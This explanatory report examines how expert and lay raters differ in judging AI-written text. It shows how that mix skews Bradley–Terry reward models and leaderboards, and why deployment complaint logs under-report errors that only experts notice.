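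| Question | Readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | AI trained on the author's books: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA-trained | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Which is better written? | General | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA-trained | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

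The trained readers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, agreement was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. That means two trained readers picked the same passage about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. On style, the scores were 0.58 and 0.10.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report majority verdicts from panels of three trained readers and panels of five lay readers, drawn from 28 and 131 people respectively. The trained panels preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, a higher rate than among individual trained readers, because a majority vote removes some random variation. The lay panels preferred the human passage in 44% of pairs. With only 150 pairs, that is too close to an even split to establish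 a lean towards AI, so the evidence for that lean comes mainly from the larger group of 516.

### What changed when the model had read the books

In the later round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages and trained each version to write the passages from summaries. They excluded from the training data the passages that the MFA writers had imitated.

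The trained readers now preferred the AI. Their preference was modest on quality, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%, but on style they chose the AI about three times out of four. Their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they largely agreed on which pairs had the better AI text and hadn't simply become unsure. The two rounds are not perfectly matched, since the second covered fewer authors and only one model, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned text before anyone read it.

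Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to find out what the trained readers had disliked about the prompted passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage the higher its Pangram score, but general readers showed no such tendency.

Clichés explain a small part of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection by trained readers. The researchers had a language model list the clichés in each passage and kept only those that two researchers separately confirmed. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link among the prompted passages and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is indistinguishable from zero.

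The trained readers therefore seem to have responded partly to clichés but mostly to other things. Even with two further measures of style, the analysis accounted for only about a quarter of the link. It is also correlational, so it can't show what the readers consciously noticed, though their written comments give some indication. In one GPT-4o passage, a man comes out to his family by email and gets a mild response. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two objected to GPT-4o's comparison of the man's following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two complained that its ending explained what the passage had already shown.

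The reversal suggests that trained readers disliked particular features of prompted models' writing, not machine writing as such. Fine-tuning removed many of those features. These readers' judgements of one generation of models may therefore poorly predict their judgements of the next.

### What general readers reward

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the two groups also explained their choices differently. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the complaint may be about something the imitation got right.

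Some of the contrast may come from effort or from the instructions. Trained readers' explanations averaged 126 words and lay readers' 79, but in the larger study the trained readers earned at least $75 for ten comparisons and the lay readers about $15 an hour. Everyone was instructed to judge quality by considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as natural and smooth writing, so a lay reader who chose the smoother passage was following the instructions.

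Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (*The Reader is the Metric*, 2025) looked for such differences across five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, vocabulary variety and shifts in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. The features that helped the prediction most gave a rough profile of what mattered to that reader.

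A program then sorted the profiles into two groups without information about who was an expert. One group was mainly lay readers and the other mainly critics and professional writers, with literature students in both. For the lay group, the most useful features included readability, sentence length, layers of subordinate clauses and variety of vocabulary. In the dataset where lay readers chose AI text most often, the AI texts had longer sentences and a richer vocabulary than the human ones but scored as easier to read.

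The range of themes, the rhythm of sentences and shifts in sentiment mattered more to the experts. The human-written stories they favoured also had looser links between neighbouring sentences. Smooth connections help lay readers, but critics may find them predictable and give little credit for the added readability.

Marco and colleagues argue that these are real differences in what people value, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as noise around one correct standard. But their evidence is limited because each dataset had a different kind of reader and different stories. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers and a small model, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. Critics compared GPT-4 with the Spanish novelist Patricio Pron and preferred the AI text 13% of the time. In another dataset, experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* and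 preferred the AI stories 2% of the time. The profiles may partly reflect the stories each group read, and the gap between 58% and 2% partly reflects the quality of the human writing. The MFA study avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

### Noise, blind spots or taste

Random mistakes alone can't explain general readers' preference for the prompted AI passages, even though agreement among these readers was low. They chose the AI passages 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 55% to 59%, while trained readers chose them 27% of the time. If general readers had applied the same standard as trained readers but made more random mistakes, their choices would have moved towards an even split, and they would have chosen the AI passages between 27% and 50% of the time.

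Low agreement among general readers is compatible with this lean toward AI text. The agreement score measures whether readers choose the AI passage in the same pairs. If each reader independently had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, their agreement would be no better than chance, but the lean would be real, and a larger panel would show it more clearly. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical.

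General readers must therefore share some trait that leads them to favour AI prose. They may like smooth, explicit writing, or they may not notice its clichés. The question about style helps to separate these explanations because it asks which passage is the closer imitation, not which one readers like. General readers still chose the prompted AI passage 51% of the time, compared with 29% for trained readers. If the groups differed only in taste, they should have been equally good at spotting the closer imitation. Some of the gap therefore looks like a difference in skill, assuming that the trained readers were right. There is no independent reference label to confirm that, and the passages they favoured here were written by their fellow writers.

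There is also evidence about taste. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared human and AI stories and said which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. They preferred the AI story in 67% of ratings. How readers defined kitsch strongly affected which story they called kitschier but hardly affected which they enjoyed overall. Among readers who defined kitsch in terms of fluency, 80% enjoyed the AI story more when they thought it was the kitschier one, compared with 52% when they thought the human story was. These readers had noticed a quality that a critic might object to, and seem to have liked it. Among those who defined kitsch as bad art, only 29% enjoyed the AI story more when they thought it was the kitschier one.

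Lay readers do not always favour AI text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers, who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year, compared AI translations of 15 book excerpts with published human ones. They read each excerpt straight through and then again in small pieces, and they preferred the human translations. They had no particular training as critics, but either their extensive reading or their close attention to the excerpts could explain why they differed from the general readers in the MFA study.

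Whether lay readers and experts disagree because of skill or taste therefore depends on the error. A mistranslated verb is an error whether or not anyone enjoys the sentence, and a reader who approves it lacks the skill to catch it. A lay reader who chooses a cliché-ridden passage may be accurately reporting what they enjoyed, but the choice is little evidence of whether the passage contains clichés. Votes on public leaderboards are ambiguous in the same way, because a single click can express either enjoyment or a judgement of quality.

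### Readers who know how AI writes

People can also become experts in AI writing itself. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers whether a person or an AI had written each of a series of non-fiction articles. Four of the freelancers never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5.

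Five other raters regularly used language models for writing or editing. On the same articles, they identified 93% of the AI texts and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones as AI. Over five rounds and 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once, although they had no special training and received no feedback. The group was small and not randomly selected. After one frequent user did almost perfectly, the researchers looked for four more people with a similar background.

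The frequent users knew which habits of AI writing to look for. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and they noticed vaguely optimistic endings and quotations that all sounded alike. Non-users took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, although they make more. Editors can learn these cues without a degree in writing, even though some overlap with what the MFA readers disliked. MFA graduates who never use a chatbot may not know them.

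This knowledge can go out of date. When the articles came from o1-Pro, a newer model at the time, one of the five frequent users recognised only 17% of the AI texts because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When the researchers told the model to avoid known giveaways, that reader recognised none. The other four still did well, so the majority vote stayed accurate. The study did not include models fine-tuned on one author's books. Pangram, the only detection program that had matched the five readers, almost always failed to detect prose from such models.

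Recognising AI text is also different from finding errors in it, as with the three doctors in Krichevsky and colleagues' study. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were accurate. Being able to recognise AI text can undermine a blind comparison, because a reader who dislikes AI writing can vote against it whatever its quality. When both texts come from AI, as they do in much preference data, familiarity with AI style may help a rater pick the less formulaic answer, which may not be the more accurate one.

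## How the mix of raters changes preference data

Developers pool the choices of many raters and fit one set of scores to them, whatever each rater's reasons were. If experts and lay raters tend to choose differently, the scores depend on how many of each took part.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B when both respond to the same prompt:

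P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers, and exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it. The Elo formula is the same model in different units, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

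Training runs the formula backwards. If a share p of the votes on a pair goes to A, the gap that best fits those votes is:

learned gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A real reward model seldom gets many votes on the same pair. It has to estimate the gap from features that many answers share, such as their length or wording, but developers fit it to the votes on the same principle.

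Some researchers add a rationality parameter, β, for the person who is judging:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

A higher β means that the rater's choices follow the rewards more closely. If A is correct and its reward is one point higher than B's, a rater with a β of 2.2 chooses A 90% of the time, one with a β of 0.4 chooses it 60% of the time, and one with a β of zero chooses it half the time. A rater with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer. With a β of −0.4, for example, the rater chooses A only 40% of the time.

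The standard formula has no β, so pooling votes assumes that the same probabilities apply to every rater, as Liu and colleagues explain. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the result describes an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool. Estimating a separate β for each rater lets the probabilities differ between raters, but one number still cannot describe someone who notices nearly every broken table but misses most wrong doses.

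### A correct answer against a fluent wrong one

An invented example shows how much the mix can matter. A chatbot gives two answers to a medical question. One is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but fluent. Lay raters recognise the error 10% of the time and experts 85% of the time. Anybody who recognises it votes for the correct answer. Anybody who misses it judges by style and picks the fluent answer two times out of three. The correct answer's share of the votes is then:

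lay raters: 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40

experts: 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.90

If experts cast a share e of the votes, the correct answer wins this share overall:

p = 0.4 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e = 0.4 + 0.5e

| Expert share of votes (e) | Votes for the correct answer | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65% | +0.62 |
| 1 | 90% | +2.20 |

If experts cast one in ten of the votes on this pair, a reward model trained on those votes learns to score the wrong answer higher, even though nine out of ten experts voted against it. If they cast one in five, it learns to score the two answers equally. If they cast half, it learns to score the correct answer higher, but by much less than if experts cast all the votes, so a modest bonus for another feature of the wrong answer, such as its length, could cancel the lead.

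The share of experts needed to break even depends on how both groups vote:

break-even expert share = (0.5 − lay rate) ÷ (expert rate − lay rate)

If lay raters chose the correct answer 30% of the time, it would win only if experts cast at least a third of the votes. It would win without any experts if lay raters chose it more than half the time.

Preference data favor the wrong answer when many raters miss its error and also like the same thing about it. Missed errors alone do not have this effect. If raters who missed the error chose at random instead of by style, lay raters as a group would pick the correct answer 55% of the time. If the correct answer were also the more fluent one, they would pick it 70% of the time, mostly without noticing the error in the other answer.

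The 40% is hypothetical but plausible. Based on the crowd's ratings in Wu and Aji's study, a short correct answer would beat a long one with several major errors 42% of the time. For the annotators with master's degrees, who were careful readers more than subject experts, the figure is 69%. At those rates, the correct answer would win half the comparisons if the graduates judged about 30% of them.

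Real voters also tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which an answer wins 20% of comparisons when it is 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it is 2,000 tokens longer. Some long answers deserve to win because they contain more useful information.

Scale AI tries to correct for style by adding differences in length, formatting and loading time to the Bradley–Terry formula. The correction moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. In the invented example, a correction that removed the whole appeal of fluency would raise the lay raters' figure from 40% to 55% and make the learned gap positive. But Scale AI's correction covers only features a program can count, so it doesn't adjust for confident wording.

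The same pool of raters can produce good data on one kind of error and reversed data on another. Suppose experts cast 10% of the votes, and both groups choose the better answer 95% of the time when the worse answer's only fault is broken formatting. The learned gap for formatting is then +2.94, while the gap for the medical error is still −0.20. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, 70% of all votes go to the better answer. A developer who looked only at that total could not tell that most votes on the medical pairs favored the worse answer.

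### More votes from the same pool

Collecting more votes makes an estimate more precise, whether or not it is right. If n raters vote independently, the margin of error around the learned gap, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

The table shows the results of this formula for two pools in which experts cast 10% of the votes. In one, lay raters choose the correct answer 40% of the time, as before. In the other, lay raters choose at random, so the correct answer gets 54% of all votes.

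| Number of votes | Lay raters lean towards the wrong answer: range for the gap | Lay raters choose at random: range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.59 to +0.19 | −0.23 to +0.55 |
| 1,000 | −0.33 to −0.08 | +0.04 to +0.28 |
| 10,000 | −0.24 to −0.16 | +0.12 to +0.20 |

After 100 votes, neither pool of raters gives a clear result. After 1,000, both do, but the pool that leans toward the wrong answer gives the wrong result. Collecting more votes from that pool lowers the correct answer's chance of winning a majority, from about 13% with 100 votes to below 0.1% with 1,000.

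Random voting also does some harm by shrinking the gap from the experts' +2.20 to +0.16. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of this smaller gap more precise but does not widen it. But random voting cannot push the gap below zero, so a developer with enough votes will still learn which answer is better.

Real votes contain a lot of random error. Visitors to LMArena, a public website, enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found more than 1,000 LMArena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time.

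Paid or trained annotators can be inconsistent as well. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by comparing the answers directly and once by rating each separately. An annotator's two verdicts on the same pair, counting "no preference" as a verdict, matched only 60% of the time. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement between annotators in one format did not do so in the other, so much of the disagreement did not come from the answers themselves.

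*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that differences between annotators are often systematic rather than random, and raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work also distort labels. If long shifts made all annotators skim, for example, fluent answers would get more votes, and hiring more annotators for the same shifts would not remove the effect.

Vote totals alone do not show which kind of error is present. The 45% in the example could come from a few experts and many lay raters, or from raters who each choose the correct answer 45% of the time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the other, opinions are more mixed and everybody's favourite is a, b or c.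 Both populations produce identical results for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same ranking. If users try only the top three models in that ranking, everybody in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of the divided population sees only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that protects such minorities. Ideally, for any model left out of the top k, at most 1/k of users would prefer it to every model in the top k. If experts make up a tenth of users, this rule protects them only when k is greater than ten. It also protects any other group of the same size, including people who have all missed the same error, because the method addresses differences in what people want and does not assess who is right.

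### Who votes on Scale's leaderboard

Whether there are enough experts to affect preference data depends on who uses a product and what they ask. Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers, has some of the best figures on this. Its Showdown leaderboard uses votes from members of its contributor network, who get free access to many chatbots for their own work and sometimes choose between two answers to a prompt they have just written. Of these voters, 88.6% have a degree and 56.6% have a postgraduate or professional one, but most are still lay raters on most subjects.

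*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) linked 583,043 prompts to the job titles on users' résumés. Healthcare professionals wrote 11.02% of the health prompts, legal and policy professionals wrote 3.73% of the legal prompts, and software and IT professionals wrote 30.40% of the technical prompts. These shares varied widely within each subject.

The last two columns of the table apply the invented voting rates to these real shares, as if professionals were the experts and voted in proportion to the number of prompts they wrote. These columns illustrate the effect of the mix of raters and do not estimate how often real users choose correctly.

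| Subject of the prompt | Share from professionals | Votes for the correct answer, if lay raters choose it 40% of the time and experts 90% | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All health | 11.02% | 45.5% | −0.18 |
| Causes and management of sleep problems and fatigue | 2.54% | 41.3% | −0.35 |
| Treatment of severe psychiatric disorders | 24.16% | 52.1% | +0.08 |
| All legal and policy | 3.73% | 41.9% | −0.33 |
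| Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.52% | 40.8% | −0.37 |
| Court pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.58% | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| All technology | 30.40% | 55.2% | +0.21 |
| Large-scale computing infrastructure | 50.00% | 65.0% | +0.62 |

Raters are least likely to be professionals on questions that members of the public ask about their own lives. Professionals also ask harder questions. A classifier rated 61.2% of medical professionals' health prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult. Professionals' votes therefore provide little evidence about errors in answers to simpler questions, even in the same subject.

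A job title is only a rough guide to expertise. A language model sorted the titles into just 12 groups, so a dermatology nurse and a psychiatrist would both count as healthcare professionals on a question about psychiatric drugs. The prompts in the table came from ordinary conversations rather than votes, and users can decline to vote, so professionals' share of the votes may be different.

Gu and colleagues found that a user's profession helps to predict which AI model the user prefers, even after accounting for topic and style. They fitted two statistical models to a separate set of 108,176 comparisons, one with profession and one without, and measured how much better the one with profession predicted the votes. The test statistic was 304.65. If profession made no difference, the statistic would average about 209, the number of extra parameters, and would reach 304.65 less than once in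 1,000 tries.

The effect may be small for a typical vote. Without the control for topic, the statistic was 392.62, so controlling for topic removed about half of the excess over 209. Gu and colleagues give no effect size, but if the test used all 108,176 comparisons, adding profession raised the probability assigned to users' actual choices by an average of only about 0.14% of its value, and chance would account for around two-thirds of that. The effect could still be large in particular professions. For example, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher on coding tasks than other users did.

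Nobody checked whether the preferred answers were correct, so the test cannot show that professionals caught more errors. Professionals may have had different tastes or asked different questions. Controlling for broad topic does not remove the difference in difficulty between a surgeon's question and a patient's.

Scale AI also has a commercial interest in finding that profession matters, because it can supply raters with known professions. According to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, Scale AI has received $14.3 billion from Meta, which builds its own models. Scale AI has promised not to share the votes behind its ranking with outsiders, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the leaderboard but also prevents independent researchers from repeating the test.

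### Arena's expert ranking

LMArena, since renamed Arena, publishes a separate ranking for expert prompts. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, at 1,460 and 1,465 points, but on expert prompts Opus led by 105 points, 1,545 to 1,440. At these scores, Opus would be expected to win 49% of general comparisons with Grok and 65% of comparisons on expert prompts.

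The ranking cannot show whether experts noticed errors in Grok's answers that other people missed, because LMArena selects the votes by their prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model classifies each prompt by whether it reflects expert-style reasoning, and about 5.5% of prompts qualify. The language model is not given the answers, and nobody checks the credentials of the person who wrote the prompt.

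LMArena's examples of expert prompts include a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might write this prompt, but so might a student who has just learned of the theorem and could not tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Conversely, a cardiologist who types a short, casual question about a heart drug may not count as an expert.

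The expert ranking therefore differs in both its raters and its questions. Opus may be better at difficult questions in ways any voter can see. Testing whether the raters or the questions explain the result would require experts and lay raters to judge the same answers.

LMArena compared expert prompts with a broader set of hard prompts, using equal numbers of votes. The scores of the top 30 models spread over 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. Difficulty, as LMArena had previously defined it, therefore explains only part of the wider spread on expert prompts. But the expert prompts may be harder still, so the rest of the increase does not measure what experts notice.

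There is some evidence that the expert ranking reflects professional opinion. LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that uses expert judgements of professional tasks, and the models in both were in nearly the same order. But the comparison covered only a handful of models, and models that are good at hard tasks should do well in both rankings whoever judges them.

The 105-point gap is also an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical model's score would change. Of the 139 models LMArena analysed, Opus 4.5 gained the most on expert prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, because a month earlier even the least certain scores among the top 30 on the expert ranking had margins of error of about 36 points.

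Arena has more direct evidence that popular models are not always accurate. In *Factuality in the Arena* (2026), Arena used AI search agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. About 87% of the claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models' scores from votes had only a weak positive correlation with their scores for factual accuracy.

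Some of that weakness is legitimate, because users have good reason to vote against a model that refuses to answer, even though it makes no false claims. It is also unclear from the result whether voters fail to penalize false claims because they lack knowledge or because they don't check them. Arena itself describes such checking as slow and laborious.

Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. *LMArena Raises $150 Million* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and Angelopoulos writes in *$100M in eight months* that its annualised revenue is above $100 million. Detailed rankings by profession or difficulty give Arena more to sell. But the comparison of Opus and Grok was not favourable to xAI, so there is no sign in this case that Arena favoured a customer.

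### Datasets that record raters' expertise

To replace the invented 40% and 90% with measured rates, researchers would need experts and lay raters to judge the same pairs of answers. They would also need a record of each rater's expertise in the subject and a reference label for each pair. Existing datasets have some of these features.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) included 33,000 conversations with crowd votes and 3,000 expert-level annotations. The annotations came from MT-bench, which uses a separate set of questions, so differences between the two sets could be due to the questions as much as the judges. LMArena later released 5,000 expert conversations, but "expert" refers to the prompts, not to users with verified expertise. The MFA study had experts and non-experts judge the same passages, but it had no independent judgment of which passages were better.

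*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) records expertise better, because its dataset distinguishes evaluators who know robotics, aerospace, both or neither. The researchers use it to test whether people with more similar backgrounds judge proposed solutions more consistently. Consistency would make a group's preferences easier to learn, but it wouldn't show that the group's judgments are accurate.

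Cost helps explain the shortage of suitable data. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that people qualified to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire. It also reports that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. In those cases, a developer who buys more non-expert votes to save money may gain nothing from them.

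## What deployment records show and leave out

Few experiments have experts and lay people judge the same answers, but every large provider has records of real use, which cover far more conversations than any experiment. Most entries begin when a user notices something, so the number of complaints about a fault depends on who saw it as well as how often it occurred.

### How many reports a fault produces

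The number of reports that a provider can expect about an error class is:

expected reports = number of errors × sum over user groups of (share exposed × detection rate × reporting rate)

The share exposed is the fraction of the errors that a group's members see. The reporting rate is the fraction they report of the errors they notice.

Suppose a medical chatbot makes 1,000 dosage errors and 1,000 formatting errors in a month, and each error reaches one user. Clinicians are 11% of users and see 11% of each kind of error. That figure is about the share of health prompts that Gu and colleagues traced to healthcare professionals, and the other rates are invented. Clinicians notice 70% of the dosage errors they see and other users notice 10%, while both groups notice 90% of formatting errors. Clinicians report 10% of the errors they notice, and other users report 5%.

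dosage errors: 1,000 × (0.11 × 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 12.15

formatting errors: 1,000 × (0.11 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.05) = 49.95

| | Dosage errors | Formatting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians see | 110 | 110 |
| Clinicians notice | 77 | 99 |
| Clinicians report | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Other users see | 890 | 890 |
| Other users notice | 89 | 801 |
| Other users report | 4.5 | 40.1 |
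| Total reports | about 12 | about 50 |

Formatting errors and wrong doses are equally common, but the provider receives four times as many reports of formatting errors. If it ranked problems by the number of reports, it would work on formatting first, although a wrong dose can do much more harm.

Making it easier to report errors would not solve this. Doubling both reporting rates would double both totals and leave the ratio unchanged. If users reported everything they noticed, the provider would get 166 reports of dosage errors and 900 of formatting errors. The gap would be wider than before because clinicians would no longer report at twice the rate of everyone else. The other 834 dosage errors would still go unreported because the people who saw them did not recognise them.

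Clinicians send 63% of the reports about dosage errors. If they all moved to a specialist product and lay users took their place, reports of dosage errors would fall from 12 to 5 a month, and the provider might conclude that the model had improved. A change in one error class can also make another look more or less serious. If the provider halved the formatting errors, the share of reports about dosage errors would rise from 20% to 33%, even though those errors had not become more common.

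Changes in small counts are also hard to detect, because a monthly count that averages 12 typically varies by three or four in either direction by chance. If the provider halved the dosage errors, the expected number of reports would fall from 12 to 6, and the change might not be clear from one month's figures. Halving the formatting errors would reduce the expected number from 50 to 25, which is much easier to see.

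In principle, a provider could correct for all this by dividing the number of reports by the chance that an error gets reported. In the example, that chance is about 1.2% for dosage errors, and dividing 12.15 reports by 0.01215 gives the original 1,000 errors. But the provider would need to know the detection rates, which it can't learn from reports alone. It would have to show users known errors and count how many they noticed.

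### Complaints, repeated questions and accepted code

Real users may report even less than those in the example. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked the dislike button 65 times, or about once every 615 sessions, and typed 199 complaints into the conversation. Nobody counted the faults that users noticed, so the reporting rate is unknown. If users had noticed a fault in one session out of ten, they would have clicked dislike for about 1.6% of those faults.

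Because ratings are scarce, providers also look for indirect signs of dissatisfaction. In the same sessions, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one, together more than 200 times the number of dislikes. They also found 756 "skims", in which the user sent a new message too soon to have read the whole answer.

These signs are more common, but most still depend on what users notice. A user who believes an incorrect dose, for example, has no reason to ask again. Skimming is especially hard to interpret, because a user who barely read an answer may have been bored by it but is unlikely to have found an error in it.

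Hong and colleagues also categorized the main fault in each of 1,000 answers that had drawn a negative reaction. A language model described the faults, and people checked the resulting categories. The most common fault was excessive length or repetition, at 34.3%, followed by incomplete work at 24.8%. Factual errors made up 11.0%, and other problems with the reliability of the information made up 10.1%.

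The share of bad answers that are inaccurate could be higher than the roughly one-fifth of complaints that concern factual errors. Anyone can see that an answer is too long, so length should be over-represented among complaints, just as formatting errors are in the invented example. Users do seem to care about accuracy, since accurate answering was the most common explanation for 1,000 positive reactions. But these explanations are a model's guesses about what users thought, and the researchers had selected clear and representative cases, so the percentages may not match those for all complaints.

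Even people have trouble telling from a transcript how a user reacted. Three customer-service professionals each read 50 exchanges and tried to identify the ones the user had liked. They were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Written messages contain more information than clicks. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the Google developers' prompts, it found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number with a rating. Most of the feeling was negative. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. A written correction is also more useful than a thumbs-down when it names the fault, as it may. But Nam and colleagues warn that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

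With coding assistants, providers can also see how much of the output users keep. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In 41% of the sessions, the AI agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's work in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote part of the code themselves.

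Baumann and colleagues ran a program that scans code for security weaknesses, so finding them did not depend on the developer noticing. Per line saved, vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many weaknesses as people writing alone, and about 3.2 times as many as people and agents writing together. Yet developers kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, so a provider that treated kept code as a sign of quality would miss the weaknesses developers didn't notice and conclude that vibe coding worked better. The higher acceptance may come partly from developers checking less, although Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may also have suited the task better. The ratios do not measure the effect of vibe coding alone, because a scanner can raise false alarms and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of software.

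These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Evidently, users can complain often about some faults and still leave many others unmentioned.

Whole sessions can also be missing from the logs. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned a further 20% of all sessions and these were not logged, scoring them as zero would lower the average to 58.6.

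### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

Few providers have published evidence on how outcomes in deployment vary with a user's expertise. The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for delegating programming and other computer work to its Claude models.

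A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Anthropic did not ask users about their qualifications. The model based its rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating applies to the task, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert.

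Other classifiers judged whether each session had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" if it was judged successful and had at least one firm sign that the work was done, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or explicit confirmation from the user. Signs of failure included error messages, failed tests, repeated attempts and objections from the user. Sessions with strong signs of failure counted as troubled. A troubled session counted as abandoned if it failed and no code had been written.

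| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

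These figures compare sessions from the same month, on the same subject and kind of work, with a similar estimated value and users in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

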